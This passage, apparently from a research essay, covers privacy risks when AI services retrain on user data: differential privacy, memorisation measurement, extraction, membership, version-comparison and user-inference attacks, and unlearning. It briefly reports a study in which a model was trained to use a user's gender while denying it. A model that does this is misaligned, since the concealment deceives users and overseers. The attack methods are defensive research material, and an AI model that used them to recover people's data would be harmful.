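The proof for resets puts no limit on Xₜ, so if all 200 queries arrive in one long episode, I(U; Xₜ) covers all of them. Limiting query length would hardly help. Each random token in the capacity experiments carried 11 bits, so three were enough for a 33-bit identifier. Ordinary language is more predictable, but a full name and a postcode still take only a few words. How well models use very long contexts has to be tested experimentally.

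Xₜ can also grow because the user's own software keeps the history. Software on the woman's computer could save every conversation to a file, which she could delete, and attach that file to her next query. The server would reset perfectly and I(U; S) would stay at zero, but I(U; Xₜ) would grow all year as long as she kept the file.

The calculation also depends on S including everything that a later episode can read. If a tool has a memory database, an engineer who counts only the weights will miss the information that the database carries over. For the operator, the relevant state also includes the logs, which remain after the model is reset. An outsider who can only type questions into the tool gets answers that depend only on S and the outsider's own words, so the answers cannot reveal more about past users than S contains. After a perfect reset to weights that never included user data,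 they cannot reveal anything about past users.

Training between resets changes the starting state. Suppose the operator trains an adapter on each month's logs and starts every episode of the following month with that adapter. Within a month, no query affects the next, but I(U; S) is no longer zero. If each new adapter replaces the last, the limit stays at what one adapter can hold, about 80 million bits at the measured capacity. If the operator merges each adapter into the main weights and trains a fresh one, the limit on how much training can have stored rises by about 80 million bits a month, to about 960 million after a year.

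Finally, mutual information is an average and doesn't measure harm. A single bit can be trivial, or it can reveal that someone is pregnant. For a service with 100 million users, 80 million bits is less than one bit per user, but those bits could hold full identifiers for 2.4 million people and nothing about the rest. In their 2025 experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that as the training set outgrew a model's capacity, it became harder to tell whether an average passage had been part of it, which protects people whose data is average but not necessarily anyone else.

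A model is more likely to store information that is repeated in its training data. In the experiment with planted secrets, supervised fine-tuning stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number when the number appeared once, and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times. A woman who mentions the same doorway in 30 of her queries is closer to the second case. An operator can give her a specific guarantee only by limiting how much any one person's data can change the result of training, usually by adding noise.

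## Privacy budgets for systems that keep learning from queries

*Differential privacy* quantifies that limit. A differentially private system can learn what its users have in common, but one person's data changes the probability of any output only slightly.

Suppose the operator of the design tool wants to know how many customers' households include a wheelchair user, and asks each customer to flip a coin before answering. On tails, she answers truthfully. On heads, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Someone whose household includes a wheelchair user then says yes with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. A single yes is weak evidence about that customer's household, but the operator can still estimate the total. If 30% of the answers are yes, about 10% of households include a wheelchair user.

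The general definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1, and δ is zero. An observer who started with even odds about the woman's household could become at most 75% sure after seeing her answer. With ε = 0.01 the limit would be 50.25%, and with ε = 10 it would be 99.995%.

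The δ term allows for rare failures. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) mentions a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's raw data. This procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so researchers recommend a δ far below 1/n.

The guarantee does not cover inferences from facts about people in general. If the training data shows that customers who want low worktops usually have a wheelchair user at home, a differentially private model can learn this and apply it to the woman's next query.

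### One query or a whole history

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010), Dwork, Naor and colleagues distinguish *event-level* privacy, which hides whether a single interaction took place, from *user-level* privacy, which hides everything a person ever sent. They consider event-level privacy sufficient for a website where people checked themselves for swine flu symptoms, probably once each, but not for a search engine.

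The design tool is more like the search engine. Suppose the operator guarantees ε = 0.1 for each query. An observer who was 50% sure that the woman asked for a ramp could become at most 52.5% sure. But the guarantee weakens as more records change together. For 200 queries, the limit on ε is 200 × 0.1, or 20, which would allow the odds to shift by a factor of 485 million. The facts that identify her household come from the pattern across her queries, so an event-level guarantee can hide each query and still leave the pattern exposed.

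Event-level accounting can also understate how much repeated training reveals about a person. If the operator trains each month's model only on that month's queries, it uses each query once, and the privacy loss per query never rises. But the woman sends new queries every month, and the models together can reveal more about her than any one of them.

### What repeated use costs

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives an example of how individually harmless statistics can reveal private information when combined. An employer that pays for health insurance may see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. One total reveals nothing about any one person, but if the total rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant. Adding independent noise to each total would hide the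 change, but less effectively as the employer sees more totals.

Under *basic composition*, k procedures that each satisfy ε-differential privacy and use independent noise together satisfy kε-differential privacy. Because the noise is independent, the probability ratios multiply and their exponents add. Steinke compares this to dividing a sum of money. The operator sets a total *privacy budget*, and each use of the data leaves less of it for the others.

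Basic composition covers the worst case, in which every draw of noise happens to favour the same conclusion. In Steinke's example with k noisy totals, this has a probability of only 1 in 2ᵏ. *Advanced composition* ignores such events up to a small probability δ′ and gives a total of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

*Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) credits this formula to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. The first term allows for bad luck and grows with the square root of k. The second limits the average loss and grows in proportion to k. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) roughly halves the second term for small ε. With ε = 0.01 per use and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the totals are:

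| Uses of the same person's data | Basic | Advanced | 2013 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 | 103 |

A service that retrains every week reaches 1,000 uses after 19 years. An observer who began with even odds about a fact could then become about 85% sure by the advanced formula, so the guarantee still gives some protection. A system that updates every minute reaches a million uses in under two years, by which point ε = 103 and the guarantee is worthless in practice.

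In the 2013 formula, the average loss is 0.05 after 1,000 uses and 50 after a million. Dividing by ln 2 converts these to upper limits of 0.07 and 72 bits of information about one person. The second limit is more than twice the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world.

Endless retraining on the same people's data therefore exhausts any fixed budget if each round uses the same amount. An operator can limit the total only by giving each round a smaller share. For 120 monthly rounds, a total of ε = 1 with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ leaves about 0.017 per round. That is enough for simple statistics about a large population. If a million customers each count once, the noise on the number who need a step-free entrance has a standard deviation of 84 people, or less than 0.01% of the customers. Training a language model within such a small share is much harder because training has to adjust millions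 of numbers.

Predicting queries can make answers more accurate within the same privacy budget. In *LAPRAS*, Mundra, Sealfon and colleagues (2026) prepared noisy answers to the database queries that a predictor listed as likely, reused them without drawing further on the budget, and used the rest of the budget for other queries. On one dataset with ε = 1, this cut the median error from 193 to 14 when nearly all the queries had been predicted. When almost none had, the error was 202, compared with 187 for a method without predictions. If too many unexpected queries arrive, the system stops answering them.

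Some systems cannot keep their total privacy loss low. In *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016) studied automated market makers, which set prices from earlier trades. They proved that, under general conditions, capping how much money such a market maker can lose forces e^ε to grow faster than the number of trades.

An operator could also keep a separate privacy budget for each customer and stop training on that customer's data once the budget runs out. Retraining could then continue as long as new customers kept arriving, but the system would stop learning from its most loyal customers.

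### Counting for years on one budget

Composition uses up much of the privacy budget when every release is computed afresh from the same data. Dwork and colleagues, and independently Chan, Shi and Song (2010), found that a running count can be released without most of this privacy loss.

Suppose the operator publishes a running total of ramp requests every minute for two years, about a million minutes, with a budget of ε = 1 for the whole series. One request changes every later total. If the operator adds fresh noise to each total and divides the budget equally by basic composition, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 1.5 million. Adding noise once to each minute's count and summing the noisy counts is far more accurate, but the error still grows to a standard deviation of about 1,450 by the end.

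The *binary tree mechanism* adds noise to subtotals instead. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, and stores one noisy subtotal for each block. The total after 13 minutes is the sum of an 8-minute block, a 4-minute block and a 1-minute block. Over a million minutes, each request falls into only 20 blocks, so the mechanism divides the budget among 20 subtotals. Any running total adds up at most 20 subtotals, which keeps its standard deviation below about 127. Doubling the period to four years adds one more block size and raises this limit to about 136.

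The error is *polylogarithmic*: it grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, by Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), proves that with δ = 0 no method's error can grow more slowly than the tree's, even if the method is given the entire stream in advance. Harrison and Leeman also proved this in 2026.

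Counting matters for AI because training also involves a running total. Each batch of data adjusts the weights, and the current weights reflect the sum of the adjustments so far. Bairaktari and colleagues describe how researchers have used this idea to build private training methods, including for *federated learning*, where phones train on their own data and send only the adjustments to a server.

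The calculation for ramp requests assumes that each person makes at most one. To protect a woman who makes up to 200, the operator would need to add 200 times as much noise or count only her first few requests. Dwork and colleagues showed that user-level privacy rules out reasonably accurate running answers for quantities that can repeatedly rise by large amounts.

### Protecting the memory itself

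A noisy total can protect the woman from people who read it, but the operator's server may still store the exact count and her original requests, which an employee, a hacker or a court order could expose. *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, also 2010) therefore proposed *pan-privacy*, which extends the guarantee to cover a system's internal state, here called carried state, as well as its answers.

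One of their algorithms estimates what fraction of a population has ever used a service. It selects a random sample of people and stores one bit for each, initially set by a fair coin. Whenever someone in the sample uses the service, the algorithm redraws that person's bit with a slightly higher chance of a 1. With ε = 0.5, the chance rises from 50% to 62.5%. If 55% of the stored bits are 1s, the operator can work out that about 40% of the sample has used the service.

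Using the service 200 times has the same effect on the bit as using it once, because each new draw replaces the last. An intruder who finds a 1 next to the woman's name has slightly more reason to think she is a customer, but learns nothing about how often she used the service. The guarantee is user-level and covers both a look at the memory and the published estimate, with a total privacy loss of 2ε. The algorithm has to read each request, so it must discard the original immediately.

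This protection holds against one intrusion. Someone who intrudes repeatedly can compare the state before and after a particular query. Dwork and colleagues showed in the continual-observation paper that a pan-private counter built to withstand n intrusions must have an error of at least about √n. If the counter is under constant surveillance for a million steps, the minimum error is around 1,000.

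An operator could apply the same standard to a model's weights, which are carried state that anyone with the model file can inspect. Adding noise during training would protect the weights, while adding it only to the model's answers would not. The queries in the training logs would still be exposed until the operator deleted them.

### A predictor that learns from its questions

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a system could answer an unlimited stream of yes-or-no questions accurately while protecting both its training data and the people asking.

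Suppose a tool has to learn from labelled examples the threshold height above which a front door needs a folded ramp. Without differential privacy, the number of examples it needs depends on the accuracy required, not on how finely the heights are measured. With differential privacy, the number grows with the number of possible heights, and if heights can take infinitely many values, no number of examples is enough. This is partly because a threshold that fits the examples has to lie between two of them, so its position can depend on a few people's data.

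Keeping the learned rule secret and releasing only answers avoids this problem for a single question. But every answer reveals a little about the training data, and earlier methods could answer at most about as many questions as the square of the number of training examples.

Naor and colleagues proved that keeping the learned rule secret cannot help forever if the predictor relies only on its first training set. Someone could ask enough questions to learn the rule from its answers. If the answers protected the training data, the copied rule would too, because further processing of private outputs does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The questioner would then have learned the rule privately from the original examples, which, under known limits, may require far more examples or be impossible. To answer forever with a small initial training set, the predictor needs another source of information.

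Their predictor learns from the questions, which have no labels but show which door heights come up in practice. This creates a new risk, because the answer to one customer may now depend on what another asked, so their privacy guarantee covers the questions as well. An attacker who chooses all the questions except the woman's, and sees all the answers except hers, should still learn very little about what she asked.

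The predictor works in rounds:

1. It divides its current labelled examples into groups and trains a separate classifier on each group, without adding noise.
2. It answers each question by a noisy majority vote of the classifiers. One person's example belongs to one group, so it can change only one vote.
3. It spends most of its privacy budget on close votes. When nearly all the classifiers agree, a single vote cannot change the result, and the answer costs almost nothing.
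4. At the end of the round, it relabels the questions so that a single rule fits them all, then uses them as the examples for the next round.

Ignoring constants, 1,000 classifiers can answer about a million questions before the budget runs out, so each round produces more examples than it started with if the first training set is large enough. The required size grows roughly with the square of the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complex the possible rules are. Thresholds have a low VC dimension, so a small first training set is enough even when the heights can take infinitely many values. Each round also uses its budget on new records, so privacy loss doesn't build up on the old ones.

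The guarantee covers one question at a time, so 200 questions from the same woman could still reveal a lot about her. It protects people from outsiders but not from the operator. The classifiers inside the predictor can memorise examples, which Naor and colleagues accept because outsiders never see the classifiers. Anyone who stole the server's contents would get those classifiers and the stored questions. The general method can also take an impractical amount of computing time.

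*Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024) addresses two other weaknesses of the original predictor. The predictor assumes all questions come from the same population as the training data, and a few unusual or malicious questions can spoil the examples for later rounds. The paper shows that a modified version can stay accurate even if attackers write a fixed share of the questions, but this version needs more training data. With a permitted error of 10% and half of the questions genuine, the formula gives about 20 times as much, ignoring constants.

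The other weakness is that δ must be much smaller than one divided by the number of questions. A smaller δ requires a larger first training set, so the original predictor could not really run forever. Stemmer's relaxed definition of privacy removes this dependence on the number of questions. The paper also gives efficient methods for two simple families of rules, including rules that check whether several measurements all fall within given ranges. Neither paper covers systems that generate text, such as language models.

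### Adding noise to training

For language models, the usual approach is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, each example produces a *gradient*, which indicates how to adjust the weights to predict that example better. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, a step called *clipping*, which limits how much any one example can change the weights. It then adds random noise in proportion to the limit, updates the weights, and repeats with another batch of examples. A composition formula gives the total privacy loss over all the steps.

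The finished weights satisfy the guarantee, so users can query the model any number of times without further privacy loss for the people in its training data. Noisy answers from a secret model, by contrast, use up the budget as people ask questions. Training again on the same people's data still adds to their total privacy loss.

Google used this method to train *VaultGemma* (2025), an open model with a billion parameters, from scratch. Each step combined about 518,000 sequences, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. This noise is large compared with any one sequence's contribution but tiny compared with the combined total. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

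Privacy protection greatly reduced accuracy. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, VaultGemma scored 52% and Gemma 3 scored 71%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, which may explain part of the gap. Google's team compared VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. But when they gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, they detected no case where it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had reproduced some.

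Fine-tuning with noise starts from a model that already writes well, so the noise does less damage, but the model may also learn very little. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, treating each 512-token sequence as a record. The model then wrote articles about AI topics too recent for its original training data, and an automated checker compared its claims with the real articles.

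| Training | Claims supported, new AI topics | Claims supported, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

With ε = 8, fine-tuning produced no measurable gain on the new AI topics. The noisy models also filled the gaps with false claims. In a design tool, an invented building rule could do more harm than a missing one.

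Researchers are trying to reduce these losses. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, train a controller that adjusts the clipping limits and noise during fine-tuning. *DP-SelFT* (2026) fine-tunes only selected layers of a model, and notes that using private data to choose them uses up part of the budget. An operator also uses up part of the budget by choosing between finished models using customer data.

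The guarantees for VaultGemma and the fine-tuned GPT-J apply to individual sequences, but a customer's data usually fills many. Suppose a service trained on its customers' queries with VaultGemma's settings. If the woman's 200 queries averaged 100 tokens, they would fill about 20 sequences. The general rule for groups of records multiplies ε by the number of sequences and increases δ much faster. With 13 or more sequences, δ exceeds 1 and the rule gives no guarantee, although an analysis of the particular training run might give a better result.

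User-level training would combine everything the woman wrote into one contribution and clip it once. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact has to appear several times before a model trained with noise learns it. When each sequence counts separately, a woman who mentions the same doorway in 30 queries can supply that repetition by herself. Under user-level training, other customers would also have to mention the doorway for the model to learn about it.

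## Experiments on user data memorised in fine-tuning

When an operator fine-tunes a model without adding noise, only the model's capacity limits what it can retain about one customer. Experiments are needed to show how much of the woman's 200 queries would remain in the weights, who could recover it, and whether the next round of training would erase it.

### How researchers measure memorisation

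*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) introduced one test for memorisation. Researchers add a *canary*, such as a made-up four-digit door code, to the training data and then check how highly the model ranks it among all 10,000 possible codes. The canary's *exposure*, in bits, is log₂ of the number of possible codes minus log₂ of its rank. A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3 bits, and one ranked 100th has 6.6.

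A model cannot work out a random code, so a high rank has to come from memory. But facts about the woman predict one another, so a model that has stored the fact that her worktop is low can guess that her shower is step-free. Canaries may therefore overstate how much a model stores about her and understate how much it can infer.

*Extraction* means prompting a model and checking whether it produces text from its training data. Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered verbatim passages from GPT-2 this way. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that such work has extracted contact details, and cite Lukas and colleagues (2023) for the finding that fine-tuned models leak personal information at even higher rates.

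A *membership test* checks whether a model trained on a record that the tester already has. Models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on, but also to commonplace text, so many tests compare the model with a reference model. Tests are best judged by how many training records they catch while raising few false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, the test in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) caught 14.0% of training records, compared with 1.8% for earlier work.

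The closest thing to a controlled experiment is to train some models with a record and others without it, then compare how well the two groups predict it. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) did this in *The Model's Language Matters*, using medical sentences and ten text classifiers for each of four languages. Most sentences had memorisation scores close to zero, meaning that training on them made little difference. In English and Italian, 5% to 8% were measurably memorised. A few French sentences scored far above the rest, so some records can be badly exposed even when the average score is low.

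These methods look for traces of particular records. A design tool might instead learn from the woman's queries that customers in her town want low worktops, and start suggesting them to her neighbours without repeating any of her sentences. Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to use a user's gender while denying any knowledge of it, which shows that such hidden use is possible. To detect it, researchers would have to compare the design choices of models trained with and without her data.

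### Details that appear only in the query

Much of what the woman types never appears in the design that the model learns to produce. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether a model retains such details anyway. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge summaries at a German hospital, masking names in the target text so that they appeared only in the inputs. They then gave the model the 50 tokens that preceded a name in the records, plus the name's first letter, and let it continue. The results for fine-tuned models are averages over three to five training runs:

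| Training | Correct completions | Distinct names among them | Distinct names from anywhere in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25 | 15 | 3,974 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46 | 14 | 3,640 |
| Fine-tuning with noise, ε = 6 | 27 | 13 | 2,318 |
| Ordinary, then unlearning | 29 | 14 | 3,872 |
| Ordinary, then preference training | 31 | 13 | 2,512 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of correct completions, though individual runs ranged from 29 to 91. It did not increase the number of distinct names completed correctly, which was 14 for the fine-tuned model and 15 for the original. The original model had no access to these private records, and presumably succeeded because common names are easy to guess from a first letter. A correct completion from the fine-tuned model is therefore not enough to show that it leaked a name.

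The same caution applies to stronger prompts. Rewording the request increased one fine-tuned model's output from about 4,500 distinct names to 18,200, but the original model's output rose almost as much, from about 4,000 to 17,800.

The fine-tuned model also gave the real names in the discharge summaries clearly higher probability than the original did, which is better evidence of memorisation. On synthetic financial documents in seven languages, fine-tuning raised the share of personal details that the model completed correctly from 10.0% to 11.3%. On a smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model completed any names. In these experiments, fine-tuning on inputs that contained names modestly increased what an outsider could extract, and sometimes did not increase it. With models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, it did not consistently increase extraction.

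Repetition mattered less than it did for the planted numbers in Tan and colleagues' experiments. How often a name appeared in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only with a roughly tenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

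*Preference training*, which taught the model to favour masked text over text with personal details, reduced the number of distinct names from the records by 31%, and training with noise reduced it by 36%. The relative effectiveness of the two methods changed with model size. In single runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, preference training cut correct completions from 48 to 3, but there were 50 after training with noise.

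### What a model stores when it cannot find a rule

Some training conditions make memorisation much more likely. To find them, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split a set of records at random, trained one model on each half, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to sensitive details. Both models can learn a pattern that runs through all the records, but only one has seen any particular person's phone number. For each token, they calculated

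ln p(token | trained model) − ln p(token | reference model)

and averaged the result over the sensitive detail. If the model trained on the woman's records gives her garden depth a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.05, the difference is ln 8, or 3 bits.

The researchers used student essays containing real personal details, invented files on job applicants, and published medical cases with made-up patient numbers. Most models had between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. In tests on the applicant files and medical cases, the researchers withheld the file or case so that the model could not copy the answer from it.

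In one experiment, each applicant had a number, calculated from six details in the file by a rule the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes through the data and memorised almost nothing. When it was too hard, they could reduce their errors only by memorising each applicant's number. Similarly, a design tool can learn to calculate a ramp's length from its rise and slope, but no rule predicts the depth of the woman's garden.

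Developers usually stop training when a model's average error on unseen examples stops falling. Stopping then prevented much of the memorisation, which otherwise kept rising until about ten times as many passes through the data. But this rule protects unusual records least. In a training set of 2,000 applicants, 20 files came with a question about the applicant's favourite number, which appeared nowhere in the file. The models memorised these numbers far more strongly than when they trained on the 20 files alone. The 20 files contained no general pattern to learn, so training on them alone stopped after one pass. In the mixture, the ordinary files kept the average error falling for several more passes, which gave the models more chances to memorise the 20 numbers.

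A customer with unusual needs is in the same position as those 20 applicants. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also cite an audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues (2026), in which a membership test barely beat chance on average but was almost perfect for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

Small training sets and high learning rates also increased memorisation. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the lowest average error. An operator can therefore reduce what a model stores about each customer by pooling data from more customers, although the model then stores something about more people.

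The two-model comparison can also serve as a defence. *TRAP* adds a penalty whenever the model gives a token more probability than the reference does, so nobody has to label the sensitive details in advance. On the essays, the medical cases and the mixture with 20 favourite numbers, this removed most of the measured memorisation with little loss of accuracy. Training with noise removed as much only after losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The penalty has no formal guarantee, and the finished model has learned from only half the data. The experiments also did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

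### Whether later training erases earlier memories

A service that retrains every month might overwrite what it stored in earlier months. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) defines a record as forgotten if, a given number of training steps after its last use, a privacy attack on it succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found that standard image, speech and language models do forget in this sense, and that with large datasets they forget quickly enough to matter for privacy. Randomness in training may be part of the reason.

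Forgetting is uneven, though. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, tracked which email addresses they could extract as training went on. Models kept losing some addresses and memorising others. Many addresses became extractable only well after the model had trained on them, so a test straight after an update can miss them.

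Operators also have a reason to prevent forgetting, because new training can damage a model's existing abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing earlier training data into the new data greatly reduces this damage. The experiments concerned abilities, but if the earlier data included the woman's queries, mixing it in would give the model another chance to memorise them.

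Information can also become recoverable again after it seems to have gone. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught six models, with 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recover. When they briefly fine-tuned each model on name–address pairs it had generated itself, without supplying any real addresses, recovery of 100 target addresses rose in all six models, by 6 to 21 percentage points.

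A control experiment ruled out the explanation that the last step had simply taught the models to guess addresses better. The researchers applied the same update to two versions of GPT-2 Medium, only one of which had trained on the targets:

| Version of the model | Before the last step | After the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Had trained on the 100 addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Had never trained on them | 13% | 13% |

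The gain therefore depended on the model's history. Recovery rose from 42% to 57% even when the generated pairs used in the last step had entirely different names and contained none of the target addresses.

Work email addresses follow patterns, which is why a model that had never seen the targets could guess 13% of them. When Li and colleagues replaced the addresses with random pairings, the revival became much weaker. It also almost disappeared after *unlearning*, which trains a model to make chosen answers less likely. After the stronger of two unlearning treatments, 32% of the addresses were still recoverable, and the last step did not change that figure.

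A failed extraction test after a monthly update is therefore weak evidence that the woman's details are gone. A routine update on somebody else's data might make some of them recoverable again, especially details that fit a pattern.

### Comparing one version with the next

If an outsider can query both the March and April versions of the design tool, comparing them can isolate information that would be hard to find in either one alone. Text that the April version is much more likely to produce than the March version probably came from the data added in April.

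Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments and then retrained it with 25,000 extra tokens from 940 newsgroup messages. One phrase occurred six times in the messages and never in the comments. When the researchers compared the two versions of the model, starting from a single word, the phrase ranked second among the continuations they found. When they searched the updated model alone, it did not rank in the top 10,000. In other experiments, they extracted text even when the update changed as little as 0.0001% of the training data.

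Adding harmless text to the same update did not reliably hide the sensitive text. Returning only the model's top few predictions, rather than its full list of probabilities, made the comparison less effective without reducing the model's usefulness. Any service that fine-tunes a public model has a similar problem, because anyone can obtain the original model for comparison.

A longer series of model versions can reveal when a person's data was in use. In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated 80 updates to three small language models, with each update adding and removing up to 1% of the training data. Their attack used the exact text of a record and every version's probabilities to estimate which versions had included the record in their training data. On all three models, at least 80% of the versions it picked were correct, and it found at least 84% of the versions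 that had included the record. When the versions were examined separately, only 53% to 73% of those picked were correct. The method also worked on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters over 40 updates.

For example, someone who suspected that the woman had asked about a stairlift after an operation could estimate when her question entered the training data and when it left. Keeping fewer versions available makes this harder. In one test, 89% of the attack's picks were correct with every version available to query, 69% with half, and 40% with a quarter. Training with noise, with a total ε of 10 over all 80 updates, cut the share of correct versions the attack found from 94% to 10%, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 43% to 38%.

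Every record in the test had been in the training data at some point, so the test does not show how often the attack would wrongly conclude that a service had trained on someone's data. The attacker also needs the exact text of the record, which few people besides the woman and the operator would have.

### Recognising a customer by how she writes

An outsider may not need any of the woman's queries to find out that she is a customer. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested whether fresh samples of someone's writing could show that a model had trained on other texts by the same person. They fine-tuned models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters on Reddit comments, news articles and Enron emails, holding back 10% of each author's texts (for news, each website's) for the test. The test measures how much more probable fine-tuning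 made those held-back texts, by averaging

ln p(text | fine-tuned model) − ln p(text | original model)

over all of them. A high average suggests that the author's other writing was in the training data. In some cases the test was almost perfect.

In a simplified mathematical model, Kandpal and colleagues proved that this average cannot exceed the author's share of the training data multiplied by a measure of how much their writing differs from everyone else's. An author who contributes little and writes like other people is therefore hard to detect. The attack did well on the Enron data, which had only 136 senders. The Reddit data had 5,194 users, so each Enron sender supplied, on average, about 38 times as large a share of the data as a Reddit user. The attack's overall score also rose by up to 40% when the researchers gave artificial users a repeated feature, similar to an email signature.

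A later replication found a weaker effect. Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter model on the same three kinds of text and on comments by developers of the Chromium web browser. They tested up to 16 fresh documents per author. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, their method detected 17% of the Reddit users in the training data, 24% of the news sites, 33% of the Enron senders and 22% of the developers. Averaging the scores instead detected more of the Enron senders, 42%.

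Detection rates like these are too low to identify individual customers reliably. If 10 of 1,000 people use the design tool, a test with the result for news sites would flag two or three of the customers and about 99 other people. A positive result would be more informative if an attacker already had good reason to think someone was a customer. It also shows only that the person's writing was in the training data, not what they asked, though even that could be sensitive if the tool is mainly for disabled people.

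User inference is nevertheless close to the accumulation at issue here, because the signal comes from everything a person contributed. A customer who writes 200 queries in a recognisable style is more exposed than one who writes two, and removing her name from each query would not change the style.

### Removing duplicates, names and whole records

Deduplication reduces the risk that comes from repetition. Kandpal and colleagues found that duplicates among a person's texts made user inference easier, but that the attack also worked without them. Limiting how many texts each person contributes reduced the risk further, but only a service with many customers would have enough data left to train on. Neither measure would remove a fact that a user states once in an unusual query.

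A filter that deletes names, phone numbers and addresses before training keeps the model from learning the details it catches. The remaining details can still identify someone when taken together, as the woman's ramp, garden and snow load do. Removing some people's details may also affect others, since Li and colleagues cite Borkar and colleagues' finding that changes to one set of personal records can alter what a model reveals about related ones. Training with noise has a different weakness, because the same fact can appear in several records, as it would if the woman, her architect and her builder all mentioned her wheelchair. Szep and colleagues explain that the method protects the people who supplied the data better than the person it is about.

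Unlearning gave mixed results. Szep and colleagues trained a model to suppress 6,000 names from the discharge summaries and then tested it on different names. The model produced no fewer distinct names from the records, so suppressing a list of names did not protect people who were not on it. In the *Sleeping Secrets* experiments, unlearning targeted the addresses used in the test, but many remained recoverable.

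Retraining a model from scratch without someone's data removes that data's direct influence on the new model. But if the operator deletes the woman's queries at her request and retrains, the training data for the old and new versions differs by exactly the queries she wanted removed. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that anyone who can query both versions may then be able to recover those queries. The operator can reduce this risk by withdrawing the old version when it releases the new one, but cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

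## Experiments on retraining from accepted outputs and feedback

Instead of training on what customers type, an operator could train only on the outputs they accept and the ratings they give. The next model would then learn what customers like without training on what they said about themselves. One turn of such a loop might run as follows:

1. In March, the design tool draws eight ramps in answer to the woman's query.
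2. She picks the fourth, lengthens the landing and saves the result.
3. A filter deletes her query, name and account number, along with the seven ramps she passed over.
4. The operator fine-tunes the model on her ramp and on every other design that customers accepted that month.
5. From 1 April, every episode starts from the new weights.

Resets still work within April, but they return the system to a state that depends on March's customers. In May that state will also depend on April's customers, who chose from designs that the March customers' choices had already influenced.

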